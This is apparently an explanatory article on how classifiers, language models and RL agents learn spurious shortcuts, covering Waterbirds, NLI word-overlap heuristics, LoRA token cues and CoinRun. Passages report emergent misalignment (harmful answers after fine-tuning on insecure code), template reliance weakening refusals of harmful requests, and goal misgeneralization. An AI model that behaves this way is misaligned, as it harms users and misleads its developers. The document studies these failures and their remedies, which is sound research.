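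In the calculation for a single hidden unit, the shortcut's margin settles at γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), while the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ. At λ = 0.05, γ is 2.9, close to the margin of 3 in the example above, and the rate is 0.28. At λ = 0.01, the rate is 0.09, so the intended feature would need roughly three times as long to overtake the shortcut. By this calculation, a fixed share of conflicting examples can be enough for it to do so if training lasts long enough. But the calculation leaves out memorization, which in a finite training set can eliminate the remaining error before that happens.

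### Training on the worst group's error

Group DRO looks for the network parameters θ that make the worst group's average loss as low as possible:

min_θ max_g E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

where ℓ is the loss on a picture x with label y. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes a training picture, raises the weight of that picture's group by more the larger the loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to the weight of the group.

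With standard settings, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only to 76.9%. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy there stayed at 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. The reason is again memorization. If a network has almost no loss on any training picture, it has almost none on the worst group either, so there is almost nothing left to correct.

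Group DRO became effective once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly. With a strong penalty on large weights, it reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds. They then added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, because small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, and it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. A wider search over settings reached 91.4%. Sampling pictures from each group equally often, without group DRO, gave 88.0%. Both group DRO and equal sampling need a group label for every training picture.

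### Using the network's mistakes in place of group labels

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the order in which a network learns. The method trains a network for a limited number of epochs and lists the training pictures it gets wrong. It then trains a new network on the same data, with each listed picture repeated many times. If the briefly trained network relies mostly on the background, its mistakes will include many of the conflicting examples, so nobody has to label them.

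On Waterbirds, the list contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. They made up 19% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set. More than half of the list consisted of waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut but belong to the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed these pictures, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each picture on the original list with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the benefit comes almost entirely from the mix of groups in the list rather than the particular pictures.

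The method fails if the early network's mistakes don't identify the rare group. LaBonte and colleagues (2023) found that worst-group accuracy fell during training on one set of online comments, so the early network was less biased than the later one.

### Is the intended feature already there?

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may have no usable representation of the bird, or it may have one and give the background more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished between these possibilities by testing ordinary networks on images of birds with a plain gray background.

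| Birds on matching background in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on pictures of birds against gray backgrounds scored 95.5% on such pictures, and a network trained without any conflicting examples did almost as well on them. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a whole picture are close to the sum of its scores for the bird and for the background. The background can therefore outweigh the bird even when the network recognizes the bird correctly.

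This suggests a repair that needs little computation, called deep feature reweighting. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Deep feature reweighting keeps the earlier layers, discards the last one and fits a new one by logistic regression on a set with equally large groups. For Waterbirds, each set contained 133 validation pictures from each group, and the final weights were the average from ten such draws. A penalty in the regression drops features that don't help. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above Group DRO, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

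The Waterbirds network may have learned about birds from ImageNet, so the experiment can't establish that it learned about them despite the shortcut. To rule out this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the shortcut, and the bottom half was the intended feature. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The team then fitted a new last layer on balanced data. The new layer recovered the intended feature with high accuracy when the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the halves conflicted in as few as 1% of the original training pictures, the new layer worked for cars and trucks too.

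The intended feature can thus be missing when the shortcut is much easier and conflicting examples are absent. This agrees with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, in which the weights for XOR stay small when conflicting examples are vanishingly rare, which would leave little for a new last layer to use. The feature can also be present but too weak. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture, while people rely on shape. On pictures in which the two conflict, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, and training the entire network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. The claim in the paper's title that retraining the last layer is sufficient holds for its standard benchmarks, but less well here.

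### Where the background information sits

Later work has looked for the two features inside the network. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that a network can discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted a new classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

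In LaBonte and Muthukumar's 2026 simulations with a fixed share of conflicting examples, the hidden units split into two sets, one carrying the XOR signal and the other the shortcut. More conflicting examples made the XOR set larger. Such a split would explain why a new last layer can work so well, because it can reduce the weight on the shortcut units and leave the others alone. The evidence comes from networks with a single hidden layer, though, and features in larger networks appear to be more mixed. Fazla and Hashemi looked for Waterbirds pictures that a trained ResNet-50 represents as similar. The closest pairs they show mostly shared a background, even when the birds looked very different. The same was true of CLIP, a general-purpose model not trained on Waterbirds.

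Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced a cue, here the background of a picture, through the layers of a network. They ran the network on the picture with and without the cue. At a chosen layer, they replaced the values at the background's position with those from the cue-free run and let the remaining layers finish. They then measured how much of the background's effect on the prediction this undid, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Traces of the background first spread to other positions while replacing the values still works. In later layers, it stops working because the values at other positions are enough to carry the effect.

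Wang and Lu conclude that a correction at a fixed late stage may change the output without removing the network's dependence on the cue. This is consistent with the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached. Their method changes the weights of features, regardless of where in the picture they come from, and the Waterbirds features are separable enough for that to work. But it leaves the background information in place, so another classifier fitted on the same features could use it again. Wang and Lu's remedy rebuilds the background's values at an earlier layer. It requires an outline of the cue in each picture, which takes more work than a group label and much more than a typed instruction to ignore the background.

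### How little feedback is enough

Deep feature reweighting requires group labels for only a few hundred pictures. LaBonte and colleagues (2023) tested whether it could work without any. They fitted the new last layer on held-out data balanced by class, with as many waterbirds as landbirds, regardless of background. Over four data sets, two of pictures and two of text, this achieved on average 94% of the worst-group accuracy of group-balanced retraining. Without class balancing, it achieved 76%.

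The 94% is a ratio of accuracies, and it looks better than it is. Ordinary training with balanced classes and no retraining reaches about 85% by the same measure, as LaBonte and colleagues' own figures imply. The average also hides large differences:

| Data set | Class-balanced ordinary training | Class-balanced retraining | Group-balanced retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
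| CelebA (hair color) | 67.2% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 61.4% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 69.2% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

On Waterbirds, class balancing does as well as group balancing because the held-out set has equal numbers of both backgrounds for each kind of bird, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The algorithm received no group labels, but Sagawa and colleagues had used the same information to build the set. In CelebA's held-out set, by contrast, only 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men, so blond men make up about 3% of a class-balanced sample, compared with 25% of a group-balanced one. On CelebA, class-balanced retraining closed about a third of the gap between ordinary training and group-balanced retraining.

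Other experiments in the paper more strongly support the idea that a few conflicting examples help a lot. LaBonte and colleagues varied the amount of worst-group data in the retraining set while keeping the set's total size the same. A quarter of the full amount, which in CelebA is 23 blond men, produced on average two-thirds of the possible improvement. In another experiment, they trained on 95% of the data and used the other 5% to fit a new last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17 percentage points on three of the four data sets. This method used no group labels, even for choosing settings.

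They call this a "free lunch" and don't settle why it happens. Memorization could be part of the reason. A network has almost no loss on conflicting pictures it has memorized, but it still gets new ones wrong, so labels on new pictures provide information that the training labels no longer do. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that refitting the last layer worked much better with held-out data than with reused training data.

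### Whose labels choose the settings

Methods that train without group labels often still use those labels to choose their settings. The table lists what each method needs on Waterbirds, along with results from the paper that introduced it. The results for ordinary training come from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels on training pictures | What the validation set supplies | Worst-group accuracy |
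|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | group labels, to choose settings | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | all 4,795 | group labels, to choose settings | 91.4% |
| Just Train Twice | none | group labels, to choose settings | 86.7% |
| Just Train Twice, tuned for average accuracy | none | class labels only | 62.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced groups | none | group labels, to choose settings and fit the layer | 92.9% |
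| Last-layer retraining, balanced classes | none | class labels, on a set with balanced backgrounds | 92.6% |

When Liu and colleagues chose the settings of Just Train Twice by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell 24 percentage points, below that of ordinary training tuned with group labels. Average accuracy favors settings that do poorly on the rare groups, so choosing better ones requires group labels on the validation data.

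Choosing settings seemed to require few labels. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 pictures, and 76.0% with a twentieth. But the validation set is unusually rich in conflicting examples. A tenth of it contains about 13 waterbirds on land, which make up only 1.2% of the training distribution. A developer sampling at random from that distribution would have to label about 1,100 pictures to find 13. Finding the 133 that Kirichenko and colleagues used would take about 11,400, more than twice the size of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a validation set is normally as skewed as the training set, which would make choosing settings harder and less reliable.

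The "few labels" in these results are thus for pictures that someone had already selected or made. A developer who has only ordinary data spends most of the effort finding such pictures.

### Unknown shortcuts, and several at once

Group labels can help even if the developer's guess at the shortcut is only approximate, though a guess unrelated to the shortcut would not help. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment, replacing the gender labels with labels for a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

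With two classes and k two-valued attributes, there are 2^(k+1) groups, and the smallest soon have very few examples as k grows. Suppose Waterbirds had a second cue, such as a boat beside the waterbirds, that also conflicted with the label 5% of the time, independently of the background. Of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set, only about three would appear on land without a boat. Retraining on pictures balanced for background alone could even make the classifier rely more on the boat in place of the background, and a validation set balanced the same way would not reveal the problem.

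A developer who does not suspect a spurious correlation can still use methods that need no group labels, such as fitting a new last layer on 5% of the data, but cannot check whether they worked. On the sentence pairs, the same procedure lowered worst-group accuracy, and LaBonte and colleagues could see this only because the test set had group labels.

Results on public benchmarks are a weak substitute for such a check. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that results differ substantially between benchmarks and that the best methods on one can do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. Developers again need some idea of what the shortcut is to judge that similarity.

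## Text classifiers and language models that rely on word overlap and sentence pattern

Unlike Waterbirds, whose makers added a shortcut on purpose, text datasets contain unplanned shortcuts that come from the habits of the people who write the examples. Researchers have studied these most closely in *natural language inference* (NLI), where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either.

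### Habits of the annotators

Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI, the two large NLI data sets of the 2010s. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. SNLI's guidelines used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral hypothesis was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the contradiction was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

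Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI examples and about 53% of MultiNLI examples correctly. Without cues in the hypotheses, it could have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time.

Workers often wrote contradictions by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never". For entailments they chose more general words ("animal" for "dog"), and for neutral hypotheses they added a reason or purpose. The sample answers in the guidelines probably encouraged some of this, since they include "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. Length was also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer.

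A model can find another cue only by comparing the two sentences. Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of SNLI's entailment pairs, compared with 0.2% of its other pairs. If the three labels are equally common, a pair with this property is an entailment about 96% of the time (8.8 out of 9.2).

Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each pair correctly. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the pairs that classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The researchers concluded that the models rely heavily on the cues. The gap doesn't measure how heavily they do, because some of the easy pairs are easy for a legitimate reason, such as that a dog is an animal. Deleting the easy pairs from the training data would not solve the problem. If developers removed every contradiction containing "no",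 the word would appear only in entailment and neutral pairs and would become a cue for those labels.

### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test for shortcuts based on word overlap. They called it HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which is also the horse's name. The broadest rule it targets is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and two hypotheses:

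- "The actor paid the doctor" (entailment)
- "The doctor paid the actor" (not entailment)

Both hypotheses contain the same words, all of which appear in the premise. The overlap rule therefore predicts entailment for both and is wrong about the second. A model has to use word order and recognize the passive to tell the hypotheses apart.

HANS also tests two narrower versions of the rule. Under the first, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 10,000 pairs for each version, half of them conflicting examples. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so a model could not reject a hypothesis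 just because it described something odd.

Four models trained on MultiNLI did well on its ordinary test. One of them was BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the overlap rule gave the correct answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object.

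MultiNLI provides little evidence against the word-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify those correctly with another shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation. Without those 133 pairs, 128 of the remaining 2,286 (5.6%) conflict with the rule, which is close to the share of conflicting examples in Waterbirds.

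BERT probably did not fail for lack of grammatical information. Earlier tests had shown that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Similarly, the Waterbirds networks could recognize the bird but gave the background too much weight.

### What pretraining and counterexamples changed

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compared HANS with ordinary MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. They tested BERT and a larger version of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type.

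| Model | High-overlap MultiNLI pairs, entailment | High-overlap MultiNLI pairs, not entailment | HANS, entailment | HANS, not entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 96.4% | 82.5% | 99.2% | 12.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 97.1% | 93.6% | 99.9% | 56.2% |

BERT scored 82.5% on the MultiNLI pairs labeled "not entailment", where a model that used only word overlap would score close to 0%, so BERT had learned more than the overlap rule. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also requires grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". Some of the drop on HANS may therefore come from unfamiliar sentences rather than a shortcut.

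In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models generalize better from the minority of training examples that conflict with the spurious correlation. When these examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Training the models on suitable additional tasks at the same time improved results on difficult examples without lowering accuracy on ordinary ones, mainly because the models learned more from the same conflicting examples.

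Adding conflicting examples helps more directly. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the training data, the models' failures became less severe.

Researchers also changed how they collected data. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people tried to write hypotheses that a current model would misclassify. On data from the second round of collection, a model trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs got 43.3% right, and one given only the hypotheses got 42.6%. The researchers attributed these low scores to the difficulty of the test, because the same training data produced a model that scored about 86% on MultiNLI. But when both kinds of model do almost equally badly, the test provides little evidence about whether the full model uses a shortcut.

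### Why a model cannot simply ignore "not"

The background in Waterbirds is irrelevant to the kind of bird, so an ideal classifier would ignore it. Some text features are like this. In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", another director's name would leave the verdict unchanged. Negation is different. Take the premise "The shop is closed" and four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
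| The shop is open | Contradiction |
| The shop is not open | Entailment |
| The shop is closed | Entailment |
| The shop is not closed | Contradiction |

The word "not" appears once with each label, so it doesn't predict the label by itself, but a model that can't detect it could do no better than chance. This is the XOR rule from LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof.

Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities from the study of causation:

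- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, given an example that has both the feature and the label.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, given an example that has neither.

The director's name has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency. Negation has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on the other words. The same is true of word overlap. In an entailment with high overlap, replacing a shared word usually changes the label, but high overlap alone doesn't guarantee entailment. Joshi and colleagues call any feature spurious if it is not fully sufficient, though they concede that this may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any word.

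To test the effect of removing a feature, the researchers repeatedly deleted the directions in RoBERTa's internal representation from which a simple classifier could read it. After about 300 rounds, most information about word overlap was gone, and accuracy on non-entailment pairs with high overlap had dropped sharply. For comparison, they added two exclamation marks to some hypotheses as an artificial, irrelevant cue. Removing information about that cue from the representation had little effect on accuracy.

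Balancing the data also has limits. Joshi and colleagues trained a model only on high-overlap pairs, with equal numbers of each label, so overlap no longer predicted the label. The model still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. Recognizing those entailments often requires knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, which the model had little chance to learn from high-overlap pairs. For features like negation and overlap, a developer needs examples of the rare combinations, which equal label counts don't supply.

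### Sentence patterns tied to a subject area

Language models that answer open questions can also learn shortcuts from grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. They call a template spuriously predictive of a domain, or subject area, if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole. A model may then use the template to choose the kind of answer and give too little weight to the words.

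Shaib and colleagues' leading example is the question "Where is Paris located?", which a model correctly answered with "France". The model gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sentence pattern but no meaning. That answer alone is weak evidence of a grammatical shortcut, because a model could also give it after often seeing "Paris" and "France" together. They therefore compared the same facts in different sentence patterns.

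The researchers took facts from Wikipedia, each linking a subject to an object, such as a city to its country or a film to its genre. They gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern, worded vaguely so that it would not reveal the domain. In one example, one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. They trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 of these examples. In the cross-domain test, they put facts into patterns from other domains, such as a fact about a city's country into the pattern for film genres.

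The table gives accuracy with a fact's own sentence pattern, then with a pattern from another domain. The models are instruction-tuned versions.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
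| Paraphrase with different grammar | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

When antonyms reversed the meaning of the sentence, the models still completed the facts almost as often as with the original wording. With random words, accuracy was low in every case, so the nonsense question about Paris isn't typical of these results. Larger models handled paraphrases better within a domain, but they still did worse across domains.

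The vague wording limits what this experiment can establish. Suppose the data include a writer's birthplace and native language. If the sentence about each says only that the writer is associated with something, the sentence pattern is the only clue to which answer the developers want, so it is reasonable for a model to learn to use it. The experiment shows that a model can tie a pattern to a domain, but not how often this happens when the words make the domain clear.

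Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, on tasks from FlanV2, a collection that puts examples into fixed instruction templates. One task was to judge whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms in the instructions, accuracy fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, from 69% to 36% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 100% to 44% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33% with synonyms but fell from 67% to 22% with antonyms.

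These drops are weaker evidence than they seem. The team counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. A model sensitive to wording for any reason would probably also do worse on small variations of the templates it had already failed with.

Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results "speculative" because they could not confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and are now common. They also found that dependence on sentence patterns can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. As a remedy, they recommend more varied grammar within each domain, but they did not measure how much variety would be enough.

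### One inserted token per example

Many developers adapt a pretrained model with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The *rank* sets how many independent directions of change the additional weights can represent. In his Brown University honors thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) tested how easily a model fine-tuned this way learns an accidental cue. He inserted tokens, the short units of text that a model reads, into training examples of only one class. The tokens were dates, country names or HTML tags, which are common in real web data.

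In one experiment with two classes, every training example of one class contained a single date. Mateos Salles then added a date to all 25,000 test examples, and the model assigned 24,686 of them (98.7%) to that class. A model fine-tuned without the dates had assigned 14,003 to it. When the dates were in the other class's training examples instead, the model assigned 24,488 test examples to that other class.

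The shortcut required only one token per example, but in thousands of examples, and as in the early COVID-19 collections, no training examples conflicted with it. Mateos Salles also inserted tokens into only part of the class, and the effect was especially strong when at least half of the class's examples contained one. Even with partial insertion, no example of the other class had the token, so no training example contradicted the shortcut.

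A higher LoRA rank made the models more dependent on a single inserted token. But when inserted tokens made up 10% of the text in half of the examples, a higher rank tended to reduce the dependence. For a small model on film reviews, the difference between accuracy with and without the tokens shrank from 20.1 percentage points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64. The same model's gap on a set of common-sense questions hardly changed, from 9.5 to 10.0 points. The thesis attributes the improvement to the extra capacity a higher rank leaves for learning the actual task, but does not formally prove this.

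Mateos Salles tried to clean the training text by having language models paraphrase the examples and by correcting the grammar automatically. Neither method removed the spurious tokens consistently, and those that remained were enough to control the trained models' predictions.

### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

HANS worked because McCoy and colleagues had guessed the rule that models were following. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this guessing for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabeled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern only if its link to a label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in another.

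UNMASK also edits examples to check whether the classifier uses the link. One language model rewrites a text to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, such as by changing "not open" to "closed". Another language model checks the result. If the classifier's confidence in the label associated with the pattern drops, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct label.

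On MultiNLI, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, and confirmed nine as shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Having "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis was strongly linked to contradiction in the data, but neither classifier depended on this pattern. On two collections of film reviews, none of the patterns UNMASK could test was a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because words like "brilliant" are what the task is meant to measure.

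The confirmed patterns can then replace group labels in retraining. The toxic-comment task CivilComments groups comments by their label and their mentions of eight identities, such as a religion. Refitting BERT's last layer with UNMASK's patterns raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labeled groups.

The same repair failed on MultiNLI, where refitting BERT's last layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points without making the model more robust. A more successful method trains BERT together with a small model that is given only the suspect patterns, so that BERT learns mainly what the patterns can't explain. This raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, though the result varied by several points between runs.

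UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a short piece of code, which excludes most differences in topic and style. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) present a fine-tuning method for shortcuts that are harder to express as code. They started from a known problem called *emergent misalignment*. A model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They argue that every training example combines the task with the persona of someone hiding malicious intent, and that the model learns both.

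Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally with LoRA. In each adapted weight matrix, it finds the single direction in which the weights changed most, described by two unit vectors u and v. It then discards the fine-tuned weights and starts again, subtracting from every gradient g its component along that direction:

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

GRASP leaves in place whatever the pretrained model already represents along this direction and only prevents fine-tuning from adding to it. This is less drastic than deleting the feature, which lowered accuracy in Joshi and colleagues' experiment with word overlap.

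For the largest change to be the spurious one, three assumptions have to hold. The spurious factor must push the weights in much the same direction in every example. The task must be varied enough to spread its effect over many directions. And the link between factor and task must surprise the pretrained model, so that it produces larger gradients than the task does. Under these assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between the direction found and the true one, where 1 is perfect, is at least

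1 − 2m / (s√r)

minus a term that shrinks as the data set grows. Here s is the strength of the spurious signal, m is the strength of the task signal, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the spurious signal is five times as strong as the task's and r is 16, the match is at least 0.9. If the two are equally strong and r is 4, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

After normal fine-tuning on the insecure code, a model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions, or 4.0% when incoherent answers were left out. With GRASP, both figures were 0.0%, and the model kept 98% of its performance on the task. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

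The third test used financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of it leaned to the political right. Normal fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. Training on this data made the model's financial advice worse with either method. On a five-point scale, the score for the financial content of its answers fell from 1.69 to 0.77 with normal fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

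Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose these data sets because the assumptions plausibly held. When the assumptions don't hold, the theorem doesn't apply, but the algorithm still removes the largest direction, which could be part of the task. GRASP finds that direction without labels, so somebody has to examine it and judge whether the model should learn it.

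## CoinRun: an agent rewarded for a coin learns to run right

Every training example so far came with its own label. Reinforcement learning can provide less feedback, because an agent may act many times and receive only one reward at the end. The best-known example of a shortcut learned this way comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, the only reward comes from collecting a single coin at the far right. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

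Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Software varied the layouts of the levels, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes. During training, the coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before.

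### A failure of goal, not of skill

The CoinRun agent still jumps and dodges well, but those skills take it to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues distinguish from a capability failure, where an agent in new conditions does nothing sensible. "Goal" here describes what the behavior achieves and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example of a capability failure in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent trained to visit colored spheres in a 3D world got stuck near the edge of the map when they turned its view upside down.

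An agent that has only learned to run right will still bump into the coin in many levels, so its score can fail to show whether it was seeking the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on the same kind of levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to check whether their agent was seeking it, and the agent's average reward hardly changed. In Langosco and colleagues' version, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had a small influence.

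The coin also lay beside a wall, so the agent could have learned to go to the wall rather than to run right. To distinguish between these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right each time.

The same network also estimates future reward. This estimate, called the *critic*, is used by the training algorithm to improve the agent's choices. It was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images from different stages of levels, the presence of a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. One training run had produced two different shortcuts, "move right" in the agent's actions and "reach the wall" in the critic's estimates, and training corrected neither because both were consistent with the rewards.

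### How many displaced coins it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some training levels, varying the share from 0% to 20%. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an earlier account of the experiment, a reader took the plot to show that 2% cut the failure rate to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose, and suggested that they might have learned that running right was not enough but weren't yet skilled enough to do anything harder.

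Even 2% provides a lot of feedback. Since no attempt lasts more than 1,000 steps, 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 attempts, of which at least 4,000 have a randomly placed coin. The Waterbirds training set had only 240 conflicting pictures, which the network saw repeatedly and could memorize. This difference may partly explain why 2% helped so much in CoinRun, while 5% left the Waterbirds classifier with 60% accuracy on its worst group.

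An agent that always runs right can still get some of the displaced coins. If an agent that ignores the coin gets it 59% of the time, it misses the reward on at most 41% of the levels with displaced coins. When 2% of levels have a displaced coin, that is at most about 0.8% of all levels.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end. Agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level learned to get coins placed anywhere. But the possible positions were 10% of the level's length apart, so that range contained only three, and about two-thirds of the training levels had a coin a short distance from the end rather than at it.

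These numbers don't carry over to other tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in a maze. At first they always put the cheese in the upper right corner, and then they put it anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large. Perhaps heading for the corner lost it little reward, since the cheese was still nearby.

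### Why a reward at the end reveals so little

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to reach the coin and gets 10 points. The training algorithm spreads credit for those points over all 200 actions. Langosco and colleagues discount a reward by a factor of 0.999 for each step of delay, so the last action gets credit for 10 points and the first for 10 × 0.999^199, or about 8.2. Almost every action brought the character closer to the coin, the wall and the right-hand edge, and the credit is the same whichever of these the reward was for. The algorithm then compares the credit with the critic's estimate, but this doesn't separate the three either, because the critic has learned from the same rewards.

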